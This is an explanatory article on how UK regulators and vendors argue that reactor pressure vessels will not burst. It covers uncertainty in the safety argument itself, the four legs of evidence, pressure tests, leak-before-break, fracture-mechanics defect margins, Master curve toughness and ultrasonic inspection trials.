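Suppose a vessel's owner claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per year, but there is a 10% chance that the safety case is unsound. Suppose also that, if it is unsound, the vessel is no better than a conventional one, with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per year. The overall rate is then (0.9 × 10⁻⁷) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁵), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year. That is about eleven times the owner's figure, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is unsound.

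Both assumptions are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. The rate to fall back on might be higher than 10⁻⁵ if the flaw concerned something that conventional vessels do not suffer from, such as neutron damage. With a claimed rate of 10⁻⁷, the totals are:

| Chance that the case is unsound | Vessel then fails at 10⁻⁵ per year | Vessel then fails at 10⁻⁴ per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
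| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Calculating a lower probability of failure would hardly help. If the owner with a 10% chance of error refined its analysis and claimed 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁷, the total would fall only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. If it halved the chance of error instead, the total would fall to 0.6 × 10⁻⁶. The owner should therefore spend its money on checking the argument. Because ONR refuses to believe very small figures, an operator also gains nothing by producing one.

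To gauge how often careful arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers in medical databases would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. They consider this a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also sort errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. A vessel's safety case could go wrong in similar ways if a form of embrittlement were unknown or if the engineers left out a type of crack.

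Their closest parallel to a vessel is the safety report for a particle collider on Long Island, which addressed the suggestion that collisions might create matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The analysis did contain an error, because it took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

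They corrected it, and the estimated risk fell to less than 10⁻¹² per year, which shows that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. One objection is that if the reasoning might be wrong, the real risk could be lower than the estimate as easily as higher, especially for a vessel, where engineers deliberately choose pessimistic values. Ord and colleagues answer that an estimate close to zero can be only slightly too high but far too low. The vessel's real failure rate could be at most 10⁻⁷ below the estimate, but it could be a hundred times that amount above it.

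A second objection is that the standard is impossible to meet because no argument can be free of doubt. They answer that independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the doubt, because all of them would have to be wrong. TAGSI likewise wants a safety case to have several conceptually different legs, though how much this helps depends on how independent the legs really are.

The argument establishes that a failure probability cannot be more trustworthy than the reasoning that produced it. It does not supply a better number for the vessel. Nobody has measured how often vessel safety cases are unsound, so 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ is no more a measurement than 10⁻⁷ was. Some physicists have offered figures that would require extraordinary trust in the reasoning behind them. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the safety of the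 Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

### Whether anyone could know such a number

Downer and Ramana (2021), in *Empires built on sand*, go further and argue that probabilistic assessments of whole reactors are implausible in principle. Westinghouse, for example, calculated that its AP1000 reactor would have a large release of radioactive material once in about 27 million years of operation.

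Downer and Ramana accept that engineering knowledge is usually reliable enough. A bridge designer's theories do not have to be perfect, because bridges have a long record of standing up. For reactors, engineers have to infer the failure rate from their understanding of how the system works, using tests and models that never match reality exactly. To support a claim about millions of years, those tests and models have to be almost perfect, because a tiny mismatch that would be harmless elsewhere could outweigh the claimed risk. Reactors are also complicated, and people and equipment can interact in unexpected ways.

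Downer and Ramana add that a stated probability of failure should already include the experts' confidence in it. Experts would make little sense if they said they were 99.9999999% certain a reactor would not fail, but only 80% certain that this number was right. Downer and Ramana agree on this with Ord and colleagues, who would combine the two numbers into a single, much less impressive probability, but they doubt that anyone could do so. In their view, even if millions of years of operation proved the experts right, their claim to have known would still have been misleading.

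Some of this applies less to a vessel than to a whole reactor, because a vessel has no moving parts and can fail in far fewer ways. The major accidents that Downer and Ramana cite, such as Fukushima, happened more often than the assessments had implied, but none began with a burst vessel. They are evidence that analysts' small probabilities can be badly wrong, but only indirect evidence about vessels. The points about missing data and imperfect models still apply fully to vessels.

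Their most serious claim is that ignorance makes the reactor itself less safe. Designers need the same knowledge to make a reactor reliable as to predict its reliability, so if they cannot predict it, they probably cannot achieve it either. This claim goes too far for a reactor vessel. A climber can be confident in a rope that holds ten times her weight without knowing the probability that it will break. Engineers can likewise protect against errors they have not identified by making the wall thicker and the steel tougher than their calculations require, but only if the errors are smaller than this margin.

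Engineers reply more generally that they never meant the number as a measurement. One purpose ONR lists for reliability estimates is to indicate the level of reliability expected from the engineering arguments, which gives inspectors context for judging them. On this view, 10⁻⁷ is a grade that an inspector awards after examining the steel, the welds and the inspections. It stands for the quality of evidence that specialists demand when a failure would be intolerable.

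This is a fair description of how inspectors work, and it answers much of Downer and Ramana's criticism. ONR does not accept a vessel on the basis of a low calculated probability alone. But people can easily mistake grades written as frequencies for actual failure rates. In estimating the UK EPR's overall risk, EDF and AREVA added their 10⁻⁸ for vessel failure to figures for pumps and valves that are based on failure data. Bullough and colleagues propose scoring the strength of each leg of a safety case as its "Worth" and adding up the scores, so that a total above seven corresponds to a frequency below 10⁻⁷. The scores make legs easier to compare, but they again express a judgement about evidence as a failure rate.

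The reply also creates a problem for its defenders, because if 10⁻⁷ is only a grade, nobody has shown that a burst vessel is rare enough to satisfy the reasoning from Target 9. The target can set how demanding the inspector should be, and the evidence can satisfy the inspector, but the connection between evidence that good and failures that rare still rests on the judgement of experienced people.

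If a vessel does not qualify for the grade and the operator has exhausted every practical way of improving the case, ONR requires the operator to examine what would happen if the vessel broke, possibly including the effects on people living around the site. ONR notes that even then it would still need some estimate of how likely the break was.

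## The separate legs of evidence behind the claim

Nobody can measure how rarely reactor vessels burst, so an owner has to build confidence from several kinds of evidence, none of them sufficient alone. Britain's way of arranging that evidence grew out of a 1970s dispute over whether to build pressurised water reactors.

### From Cottrell's doubts to Sizewell B

Britain's first nuclear power stations used gas coolant at far lower pressure than water reactors need. In 1973 the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that ran the power stations of England and Wales, proposed switching to the American pressurised water design. Sir Alan Cottrell, an authority on metal fracture and then the government's chief scientific adviser, had doubts about its pressure vessel.

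He was worried because the steel was so thick. A crack growing through a thin wall tends to break through and leak while it is still short. In a wall more than 20 centimetres thick, a crack could grow large enough to burst the vessel before it broke through and leaked. Safety would then depend on inspectors finding small flaws, and on the flaws they missed growing no faster than engineers expected.

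In 1974 the government chose a British reactor design that held its fuel in many separate pressure tubes, but later abandoned it. Meanwhile the physicist Walter Marshall, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, led a study group on the vessels of pressurised water reactors. Its 1976 and 1982 reports supported the view that a vessel could be reliable enough, provided its makers and owners very strictly controlled the steel, welding and inspection. Sir Peter Hirsch, a materials scientist, took over as chairman in 1982, and the group published an addendum in 1987. That year Sir Frank Layfield also reported on the long public inquiry into Sizewell B, and the government approved the station.

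These reviewers took Cottrell's worry seriously, accepting that the vessel's safety depended on controlling cracks, and they set out conditions for doing so. According to ONR, the reviewers' recommendations covered design, manufacture, inspection, quality assurance and the monitoring of materials, and ONR's principles for highest reliability components still reflect them.

The safety case for the Sizewell B vessel had two parts. In the first, "achievement of integrity", the owner argued that the vessel was sound because its makers had followed an established code and added further measures in design, materials, inspection and quality assurance. In the second, "demonstration of integrity", the owner accepted that a crack might have got through and argued that the vessel would tolerate any crack the inspectors could have missed. The owner had to make both arguments because the second would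 be of little use if it assumed that the first had succeeded completely.

ONR treats this case as a precedent, and under its principles a new safety case should take account of any precedent. For years this caused little difficulty, because ONR had written its guidance with one experienced licensee in mind. When foreign companies began to submit designs, a workshop of regulators and industry concluded that many of the assumptions behind the guidance needed to be stated explicitly.

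### Four legs and sixteen items of evidence

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, asked the expert panel TAGSI about incredibility-of-failure cases, and TAGSI replied in 1998. The panel includes independent members. Its sponsoring organisations provide its questions and may also suggest an answer for it to comment on. In the panel's 2001 paper, Bullough and colleagues favoured dividing each leg of a case into smaller elements.

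EDF and AREVA used this scheme to check their own case for the UK EPR. They list the four legs as design and manufacture, functional testing, failure analysis, and forewarning of failure. Functional testing mainly means filling the finished vessel with water and raising the pressure above its working level.

In its 2014 principles, ONR organises the same material differently. Under the principle labelled EMC.1, an inspector must be able to judge that the component is as free of defects as possible and tolerates those it has. Under EMC.2, the safety case should examine all the relevant scientific and technical questions. Under EMC.3, the owner should supply evidence for the most demanding situations the component could face, and ONR lists sixteen items that this evidence should include. ONR does not sort them by leg, but most fall naturally under one or another:

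| Leg | What it is meant to show | Items on ONR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | The makers produced a sound vessel | Sound design concepts; a detailed specification of loads; proven materials; tests of the steel and welds; high standards of manufacture; quality management; control of repairs and modifications |
| Functional testing | The finished vessel can carry more than its working pressure | None |
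| Failure analysis | The vessel would survive the damage it might contain | Possible forms of degradation; possible ways of failing under each load; limits on operation |
| Forewarning of failure | Damage would come to light before the vessel broke | Inspection before and during service; monitoring of operating conditions; monitoring of materials; review of operation; response to deviations; lessons from other plants |

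The sorting is rough because some items fit more than one leg. An inspection before start-up, for example, checks the manufacturer's work and also gives later inspectors a record to compare with. The row for the pressure test is empty because ONR's sixteen items don't include the test, although it is a whole leg of TAGSI's scheme. ONR does require the test, but mentions it elsewhere in its principles, with a warning about what people may conclude from it.

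According to EDF and AREVA, TAGSI did not insist on any particular set of legs, as long as together they gave enough confidence in a very low failure rate. *Developments in Structural Integrity Safety Cases for Highest Reliability Components*, a paper on British practice, found designers still applying the panel's recommendations almost 15 years after it published them. The American company GE Hitachi follows them for the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor. GE Hitachi's *Structural Integrity of Metallic Systems, Structures and Components* (2025) makes five claims instead of TAGSI's four legs because it separates the choice of materials from the design.

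### What good manufacture and analysis can show

The argument from design and manufacture is that careful work with familiar materials rarely produces a bad vessel. Much of that care comes from following a design code, which sets limits on stress, minimum properties for the steel and rules for welding. ONR expects more than the code requires, so GE Hitachi also promises fracture toughness tests on the material when it is made, independent third-party inspection, and tighter limits on the composition of some steels. It will use newer manufacturing methods, such as electron beam welding, only after others have proved them and regulators have accepted them.

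Such additions can be expensive for a company with a finished design. *Developments in Structural Integrity Safety Cases* warns that a vendor may have to commit to extra inspections and material tests, or even to changing the design and how the vessel is made.

Careful manufacture makes serious defects less likely, but the evidence for it is mostly about the process. A manufacturer can follow an approved welding procedure on every weld and still leave a crack in one of them. ONR warns that records of the work are not always complete or accurate, because welders may have misrecorded a repair or inspectors may have left gaps. It suggests that licensees check a sample of material certificates, especially when the materials have passed through several suppliers.

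Owners sometimes point to similar vessels from the same factory that have run without trouble. The strength of this evidence depends on the kind of defect. A furnace at the wrong temperature would probably cause the same fault in every forging from it, so sound sister vessels are good evidence that the temperature was right. They are little evidence against a defect that arises by chance, such as from one welder's lapse. ONR accepts this kind of argument most readily for defects that would recur across vessels. When a safety case needs assurance about one particular place in the steel, ONR wants somebody to examine that place directly.

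The next leg is failure analysis, which examines what would happen if the vessel did contain a defect. GE Hitachi plans to consider several ways the vessel could fail, including buckling, gradual distortion under repeated loads, and fatigue, which is the slow growth of cracks as the load rises and falls. Brittle fracture gets the most attention, with a calculation of how large a crack the vessel can tolerate. This leg also includes operating limits, such as a maximum pressure for each temperature, because the owner must keep to the conditions that the engineers assumed.

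An analysis covers only the kinds of damage that the analysts thought of. It also cannot reveal which cracks the vessel really contains.

### What a pressure test proves

Only the pressure test puts the whole vessel under a load greater than its working load. The other evidence comes from samples, records, scans or calculations. Engineers fill the vessel with water because water hardly compresses, so a vessel that splits releases far less energy than one full of gas or steam. Before the reactor is fuelled, a split would endanger nobody outside the factory or building site.

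A successful test shows that the steel is strong enough, the walls are thick enough and the closures hold. ONR says this was the original purpose of such tests and is still the main one. A vessel made from the wrong steel, or with one section much too thin, might well fail.

Some owners would also like to infer from the pressure test that any remaining crack has some room to grow before it becomes dangerous. A vessel that did not burst during the test had no crack large enough to burst it at that pressure, and it can tolerate a larger crack at the lower pressure of normal service.

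The size of this margin depends on toughness and stress. The largest crack a wall can tolerate is roughly proportional to the square of the toughness divided by the stress, so:

critical crack in service ÷ largest crack that could survive the test = (toughness in service ÷ toughness in the test)² × (stress in the test ÷ stress in service)²

Suppose the test pressure is 25% above working pressure and the toughness stays the same. The ratio is 1.25², or about 1.56, so a crack that almost broke the vessel in the test would have to grow by about 56% to break it at working pressure. If neutrons later reduce the toughness by 20%, the ratio becomes (0.8 × 1.25)², or 1, and the same crack could break the vessel at working pressure without growing.

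A steady pressure test also does not reproduce what happens when emergency systems inject cold water into a hot vessel. ONR says more generally that the test may not represent the worst loading a crack tip could face in service.

The test can also change the crack. Under the extra load, tough steel may tear a little without breaking, which lengthens the crack. But the overload may also blunt the crack's tip, which makes the crack less likely to run later. An engineer relying on the test would need to know which effect had been stronger.

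British engineers normally assess cracks with a procedure called R6, and they deliberately assume that the steel is less tough than it probably is. If the steel is tougher than they assume, the vessel is safer than they calculate. The same assumption is unsafe when they use a pressure test to infer how large a remaining crack could be. Suppose they assume a toughness of 150, in the usual units, when the true value is 200. They will conclude that any crack above a certain size would have burst the vessel during the test. The tougher steel could have held a crack 78% larger, since (200 ÷ 150)² is about 1.78, and that crack might still be there.

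The argument therefore requires engineers to predict when a vessel would break, whereas R6 is meant for predicting when it will not. ONR notes this difference and says that nobody has yet validated the analysis of pressure tests well enough for ONR to have high confidence in the tests as protection against fracture. ONR also says in its principles that a pressure test should not be a significant argument for the absence of cracks.

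The boilers at Sizewell A, an older gas-cooled station beside Sizewell B, show both the value of the pressure test and its limits. ONR records that one boiler failed the test before the station opened in 1966. In 1996 inspectors found extensive cracks in three of the others. The longest was 4.4 metres, and some were 25 millimetres deep in a wall 57 millimetres thick. The cracks had formed during heat treatment when the boilers were being built in the early 1960s, so they were presumably there during the pressure test. The boilers were still strong enough to pass it and to run for thirty years.

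Repeating the test later in the vessel's life would answer some of the objections, because the steel would have aged by then. But the operator would be overloading a radioactive system to find out whether it might burst, and doing so could lengthen its cracks. ONR says that such tests are not usually feasible in service.

### Watching for damage in service

Design, manufacture and the first pressure test come at the beginning of the vessel's life. The fourth leg, which covers the decades that follow, is the argument that anything capable of breaking the vessel would develop slowly and leave signs that somebody would notice in time.

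Detecting damage in time is the difficult part. ONR expects an owner who relies on forewarning to compare how fast the damage progresses with how often anyone looks for it and how long it takes to respond. If a crack takes 15 years to grow from the smallest size inspectors can find to a dangerous one, an inspection every ten years gives them at least one chance to find it. If the growth takes only eight years, the crack could become detectable just after one inspection and break the vessel before the next.

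Operators monitor the plant's operating conditions as well as the steel. EDF and AREVA planned to record and count the temperature and pressure changes in the UK EPR's cooling system and compare them with those assumed in the design. Each heating and cooling cycle can extend a crack slightly, so a plant that used up in 30 years the number of shutdowns its designers had allowed for 60 would no longer have a valid analysis, even if the vessel looked no different. EDF and AREVA also planned to check the water's chemistry, which affects corrosion.

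GE Hitachi concedes that it cannot rule out stress corrosion cracking over a 60-year life. In this process, corrosion and tension together open cracks in the metal. GE Hitachi relies on inspections to control the problem, particularly where it has occurred in earlier boiling water reactors. ONR thinks this reasonable but incomplete, and wants part of any inspection programme to be "speculative", meaning that inspectors look for damage nobody expects. It observes that people first found many forms of degradation by looking, without advanced equipment.

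Embrittlement is harder to monitor, because brittle steel looks the same as tough steel and the only sure way to measure toughness is to break a sample. Operators cannot keep cutting samples out of the vessel, so before start-up they place capsules inside it that hold small specimens of the same steel and weld metal. These surveillance specimens usually sit closer to the core than the wall does, so they receive neutrons faster. If the rate is three times as high, they receive in ten years the dose that the wall will receive in thirty. The operator can then remove a capsule and break the specimens in a laboratory to estimate how tough the wall will be twenty years later.

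This is unusually good evidence because it directly measures damage that the vessel has not yet suffered, but it depends on the specimens behaving like the vessel wall. The same dose may do a different amount of damage when it arrives three times as fast, so ONR wants a margin to cover this effect. Differences in temperature, heat treatment or copper content can also make the results misleading. The direction in which the laboratory breaks the specimen matters too, because forged steel may be tougher one way than another. For the most important components, ONR asks for "fully representative samples". This is a strict condition, because a few small specimens have to represent several hundred tonnes of steel whose composition may vary from place to place.

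If the specimens turn out more brittle than expected, the operator can, for example, raise the minimum temperature at which it pressurizes the vessel or shut the reactor earlier than planned. This early warning makes the vessel safer only if the operator is prepared to act on it.

### Leaks as a warning

A leak would be the clearest warning. In some components, a crack will grow through the wall and leak a detectable amount of water well before it is long enough to cause a break. Engineers call this leak-before-break, an idea American regulators developed for their decisions about pipe restraints.

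To make the argument, an engineer compares two cracks that pass through the wall. The first is the shortest that would leak enough for instruments to detect, and the second is the shortest that would spread rapidly. If the second is comfortably longer than the first, the operator should have time to shut the plant down.

EDF and AREVA list moisture, temperature and radiation sensors, which are sensitive but don't indicate the size of a leak. They also list measurements of the water that collects in drains or condenses on cooling coils, which give some idea of the size. The calculated leak rate is also uncertain. It depends on how wide the crack opens and how rough its sides are, and debris may block the crack.

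Experience with pipes is encouraging. ONR reports that cracks through the walls of reactor cooling pipes have so far leaked and stayed stable until someone found them. In large experiments, pipes about 35 centimetres across also withstood violent, repeated loads. But most of the pipes in the incidents were made of austenitic stainless steel, which stays ductile when cold, and all were carrying normal loads when they leaked, not those of an earthquake or a sudden surge of pressure. ONR concludes that this experience "does not amount to a safety case".

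The argument works poorly for reactor vessels because their walls are thick. With a stress of 160 MPa and a toughness of 200 MPa√m, a fair value for warm vessel steel, the simplest formula gives a critical length of about one metre for a crack through the wall. Cracks that start at a surface are often much longer than they are deep. A crack that stayed six times as long as it was deep would be about 1.3 metres long by the time it crossed a wall 21.5 centimetres thick, so the vessel could break before it leaked. If embrittlement halved the toughness, the critical length would fall to about 25 centimetres, little more than the thickness of the wall. This was essentially Cottrell's worry. ONR suggests that inspectors may give the argument little weight for thick walls, or where the critical length is only a small multiple of the thickness.

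ONR also objects in principle to using leak-before-break as the main argument, even for thin pipes. An owner who claims that gross failure is incredible is claiming that no crack will come close to causing it. Leak-before-break starts with a crack that has already grown through the whole wall, which would mean that manufacture, analysis and inspection had all failed. An owner who needed to rely mainly on it would be admitting that the rest of the case was weak. ONR therefore accepts it only as supporting evidence, as a last chance to notice that something has gone wrong. Even for monitoring, ONR prefers plant inspections, which can find a crack before it gets through the wall.

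### Several arguments in place of several barriers

Bullough and colleagues call the overall result "Conceptual Defence in Depth". The owner gives several different reasons to believe that the single barrier will hold, rather than providing several physical barriers.

For this to work, no single imperfection should be able to cause gross failure. Suppose a welder leaves a crack and the inspector misses it. The vessel should still survive, because the designer chose steel tough enough to withstand a larger crack. If the steel then becomes more brittle than expected, the surveillance specimens should show this, and a later inspection gives another chance to find the crack. The vessel would burst only if several things went wrong together. This reassurance depends on the assumption that no single mistake has affected several of the arguments.

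Comparing the legs with physical barriers can mislead, because a second pump does the job of one that stops, but a second argument does nothing when a vessel bursts. Some of the measures behind the legs, such as using tough steel, protect the vessel directly, whether or not anyone writes them down. Others, such as a calculation or a pressure test, change only what people know. They are useful because they may lead an owner to reject a vessel, repair it or stop using it.

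The sources differ somewhat on how far a strong leg may make up for a weak one. EDF and AREVA say the approach is meant to let strengths in some arguments compensate for weaknesses in others. ONR wants inspectors to examine each leg separately before they judge the whole, and expects very high quality in every aspect. Bullough and colleagues similarly propose estimating each leg's strength from the information in that leg alone, which stops an assessor from being generous to a poor argument because the others are good.

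Their scoring system does not settle the matter, because a case with evidence on only two legs can score as high as one with evidence on all four. Scores of 2, 1, 3 and 2 total eight, above the threshold of seven, but so do scores of 5, 0, 3 and 0. The second case has no usable test and no forewarning, and a single mistake about how the vessel was made could invalidate most of its evidence. A high total is therefore weaker evidence of defence in depth than a spread of good scores, and ONR's practice of looking at each leg is safer.

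An owner also has to be clear about whether any other barrier exists. GE Hitachi submitted its BWRX-300 document for Generic Design Assessment, the staged review that British regulators carry out before anyone builds a design at a particular site. The document first defines "high integrity" components as those whose failure would be intolerable and for which the design provides no physical protection. A few pages later, it applies the same label to components whose failure could severely damage the core but would leave an effective containment to limit the release. The safety case depends entirely on the four legs under the first definition, but under the second it also depends on the containment, which the company would have to show could survive a burst vessel.

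## Showing that any crack left in the steel is too small to matter

No inspection can prove that a thick steel wall is free of cracks, because some cracks are too small to detect. The owner of a reactor vessel therefore argues instead that any crack inspectors could have missed is much smaller than one that could break the vessel. ONR calls this an avoidance of fracture demonstration.

A defect tolerance assessment gives the largest crack that the steel can bear. The owner must then prove that its inspections reliably find cracks well below that size. Both steps depend on data about the steel, for which the owner must use pessimistic values.

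A weakness in one part of the argument makes the other parts harder to show. In its assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR, a small pressurised water reactor, ONR warned that any cast valve bodies might be difficult to justify. Cast steel can have low toughness, so a small crack in it could be dangerous, and inspectors might not be able to find one that small reliably. The same inspection might be adequate for a tougher forged valve.

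### A worked example

The basic formula of fracture mechanics is:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here a is the depth of the crack, and σ is the stress the wall would carry without the crack. Y is a number that depends on the shapes of the crack and the component. K, the stress intensity factor, measures how severely the load acts on the metal at the crack's tip. The crack starts to run when K reaches the toughness of the steel, which has the same units, MPa√m.

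Setting K equal to the toughness gives the critical depth:

critical depth = (1/π) × (toughness ÷ Yσ)²

Suppose the stress is 200 MPa, Y is 1.12 (the value for a long, shallow crack at a surface) and the toughness is 100 MPa√m. The critical depth is then about 63 mm, a little under a third of the thickness of a typical vessel wall.

Suppose also that inspection reliably finds cracks 20 mm deep, and that engineers expect a crack of that size to grow by 3 mm over the life of the plant. A crack that inspectors only just missed could end up 23 mm deep. The defect size margin compares the two depths:

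defect size margin = 63 ÷ (20 + 3) ≈ 2.8

ONR's target is a margin of at least two at the end of the component's life, so this vessel passes. If the toughness were 80 instead of 100, the critical depth would be 41 mm and the margin would be 1.8, which misses the target. Reducing the toughness by a fifth reduces the critical depth by more than a third, because the formula squares the toughness.

The owner could bring the margin back to two by using an inspection that reliably finds cracks 17 mm deep, or by cutting the stress by just over 6%. The owner could also look for better evidence that the steel's toughness is above 80.

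### Why the target is two

If the margin were below one, a crack the inspectors had missed could break the vessel. ONR's target of two comes from precedent, in particular the vessel integrity studies that informed the Sizewell B inquiry, rather than from a target failure rate such as 10⁻⁷ per year.

A factor of two on crack size covers moderate errors in the stress and the toughness, but not large ones. Because K depends on the square root of the crack's depth, a vessel with a margin of exactly two would reach the point of fracture if the stress were 41% higher than the engineers had calculated, or if the toughness were 29% lower. This is one reason ONR wants the inputs to be pessimistic before the margin is calculated. If they were optimistic, a poor vessel could appear to have a comfortable margin.

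ONR tells inspectors to judge a margin in the light of the whole safety case, including what inspections have found and how the steel is ageing, rather than apply the target mechanically. It also wants owners to vary the inputs and see how much the answer changes. In the example, a toughness of 86 is enough to meet the target but 85 is not, so an inspector would want to know how the owner arrived at the figure.

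### What the simple formula leaves out

Y varies with the crack's depth and length. It tends to rise as a long crack cuts deeper into a plate, and it is lower for a short crack than for a long one of the same depth. The stress also varies through the wall. For example, it is highest at the inner surface when emergency systems inject cold water. Engineers therefore use computer models of the component to find K for cracks of many shapes and positions.

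The formula also assumes that the metal away from the crack's tip springs back when the load comes off. Under a heavy load, the metal between the crack and the far side of the wall may begin to stretch permanently, which makes the crack more dangerous than the formula implies. At the extreme, the remaining metal in a wall of very tough steel would give way without fracturing, because too little of it was left to carry the load.

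British engineers assess cracks with the R6 procedure, which covers both kinds of failure on one graph, called a failure assessment diagram. The horizontal axis is the load divided by the load that would make the remaining metal yield right through. The vertical axis is K divided by the toughness. A curve starts at 1 on the vertical axis and bends downwards as the load rises. The engineer plots each crack as a point. If the point lies inside the curve, the component will not fail. If it lies outside, the component might still survive, but the engineer has not shown that it is safe.

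R6 gives a smaller margin for the example than the simple formula does. If the load is 60% of what would make the wall yield right through, the standard R6 curve allows a value of only about 0.9 on the vertical axis, where the simple formula allows 1. The critical depth falls from 63 mm to about 51 mm, and the margin from 2.8 to 2.2. The vessel still meets the target, but it loses most of its surplus.

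Welding also puts stress on the steel, because molten weld metal shrinks as it cools and pulls on the steel around it. This residual stress is present even when the vessel is empty. Manufacturers reheat the weld to relax it, but some of it remains. Residual stress raises K, so it moves the point up the diagram. It does not move the point to the right, because the stresses balance one another within the metal and do not add to the load that the wall has to carry.

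Defect tolerance calculations involve so many choices that two competent engineers can get different answers. ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Structural Integrity for the UK Advanced Boiling Water* (2017) lists comparative defect tolerance calculations among the work ONR contracted out. ONR was broadly satisfied with the design, partly because the designer, Hitachi-GE, had explicitly reconciled its fracture calculations with what inspection could be expected to find. But ONR left 21 findings for a future owner to resolve, some of them about defect tolerance and inspection.

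### Which value of toughness to use

Toughness varies even between specimens cut from the same piece of steel. At temperatures where the steel can be brittle, a crack starts to run from a weak spot near its tip, and some specimens have a weaker spot than others. If the median result is 100 MPa√m, about one specimen in 20 will typically break below 62, and one in 20 will withstand more than 136.

ONR generally expects owners to use a lower bound, a value that almost all of the steel will exceed. This value may come from a general database or from tests on steel that represents the actual component. During design assessment, ONR accepts calculations based on lower-bound data, but it also expects plans for fully representative tests.

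ONR says an owner should normally use the toughness at which a crack first begins to extend when assessing normal running and frequent faults. Tough steel resists cracking more strongly once a crack has torn a little way through it, and ONR may let the owner count this extra resistance for some infrequent faults. The safety case must justify doing so, and the owner's tests must have measured at least as much tearing as the case relies on.

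Many engineers now estimate toughness with the Master curve, a formula for how the toughness of vessel steel rises with temperature in the brittle range:

median toughness = 30 + 70e^(0.019(T − T₀))

T is the temperature of the steel in degrees Celsius. T₀ is the temperature at which specimens 25 mm thick have a median toughness of 100, so a tough steel has a low T₀. The curve always has the same shape, and engineers need only enough tests to find T₀. The same theory also describes the scatter, and gives the value that 95% of specimens should exceed:

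lower-bound toughness = 25.2 + 36.6e^(0.019(T − T₀))

At 38°C above T₀, the lower bound is 100, the figure used in the worked example, and the median is 173. Using the median in the simple formula would give a critical depth of 190 mm, most of the thickness of the wall, and a margin of more than eight. The choice between the median and the lower bound therefore affects the result far more than the choice between the simple formula and R6.

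Neutrons raise T₀, which makes the steel less tough at any given temperature in this range. The following figures use the simple formula and start from the worked example, with the steel 38°C above its original T₀:

| Rise in T₀ | Lower-bound toughness, MPa√m | Critical depth | Defect size margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 63 mm | 2.8 |
| 16°C | 80 | 41 mm | 1.8 |
| 30°C | 68 | 29 mm | 1.3 |
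| 50°C | 54 | 19 mm | 0.8 |

A rise of 16°C is enough to miss the target. After a rise of 50°C, a crack too small for inspectors to find reliably could break the vessel. The table applies to relatively cold steel, such as the wall during a shutdown or after emergency cooling water is injected. At full power, the steel should be on its upper shelf, where the Master curve does not apply.

For new plants, ONR prefers relief valves that the reactor's protection system adjusts automatically, so that keeping to the pressure limit for each temperature doesn't depend on the operators alone.

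A longer planned life makes embrittlement harder to deal with. Holtec, an American company, wants its SMR-300 reactor to run for 80 years. In a review published in December 2025, ONR welcomed the company's decision to keep welds out of the part of the vessel beside the core, and its plans for defect tolerance assessments, qualified inspections and direct toughness tests. Holtec had not yet applied these methods to the design. ONR thought the company had not shown how ageing had influenced its choice of materials, and asked for more work.

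### TAGSI's cautions about the Master curve

The expert panel TAGSI welcomed the Master curve but, according to ONR, attached several cautions to its use. The American standard for the method allows engineers to estimate T₀ from as few as six specimens. By the standard's formula, that gives T₀ only to within about 15°C either way, and in the worked example an error of that size could decide whether the vessel met the target. TAGSI said that more specimens might be needed, and recommended analysing all the results together instead of averaging separate estimates made at different temperatures.

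TAGSI also urged caution in applying results from small specimens to large cracks. A longer crack front passes more weak spots, so the method lowers its toughness estimate as the front gets longer. TAGSI thought this correction became unrealistically pessimistic for very long cracks. If the median toughness of a 25 mm specimen is 100, the usual correction gives 48 for a crack front 1.6 metres long. TAGSI advised basing the correction on the component's thickness when the crack front is longer than the component is thick. For a wall 200 mm thick, this gives 68.

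Other errors could make the steel look tougher than it is. The theory describes brittle fracture and becomes unreliable when the metal around the crack's tip stretches too much or the crack tears before it runs. TAGSI thought the standard's upper limit on valid results was too loose. It wanted to allow no more than 0.2 mm of tearing or 5% of the uncracked metal ahead of the tip, whichever was smaller, unless experiments supported more. ONR accepts the Master curve where experiments have validated it, and expects any new use in a safety case to address TAGSI's points.

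### Searching for planted cracks

A defect size margin also depends on the size of crack that inspectors can find, which engineers cannot work out from the properties of steel. Inspectors examine thick steel mainly with ultrasound. A probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal, and a crack reflects some of the sound back. The delay before the echo returns shows how far away the crack is, but the strength of the echo is a poor guide to the crack's size, because a large crack at an angle to the beam may reflect most of the sound away from the probe.

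In the 1970s, an international programme called PISC began to measure how well this worked. The organisers planted flaws in welded plates as thick as a vessel wall, and teams from different organisations examined the same plates. In the first round, PISC I, the teams mainly used procedures based on the 1974 American ASME code, which gave somewhat poor results. Some alternative procedures looked more promising. Both findings were uncertain because some of the planted flaws overlapped and the organisers could not separate them.

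Crutzen, in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*, reports that the second round was larger, with 50 teams from 15 countries examining four steel assemblies that contained 120 defects, most of which imitated damage that occurs in service. Two of the assemblies included nozzles, the thick openings where pipes join a vessel. The tests lasted two and a half years and ended in September 1984. The organisers then cut up the assemblies to check what defects they actually contained.

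The code procedure compared each echo with the echo from a reference reflector at the same depth, and ignored any that were less than half as strong. When teams lowered this threshold from 50% to 20%, they found more defects and correctly rejected more of the dangerous ones. But harmless imperfections also produce weak echoes. Crutzen warns that a structure made and accepted at the 50% threshold would show many new indications when inspectors examined it at 20%.

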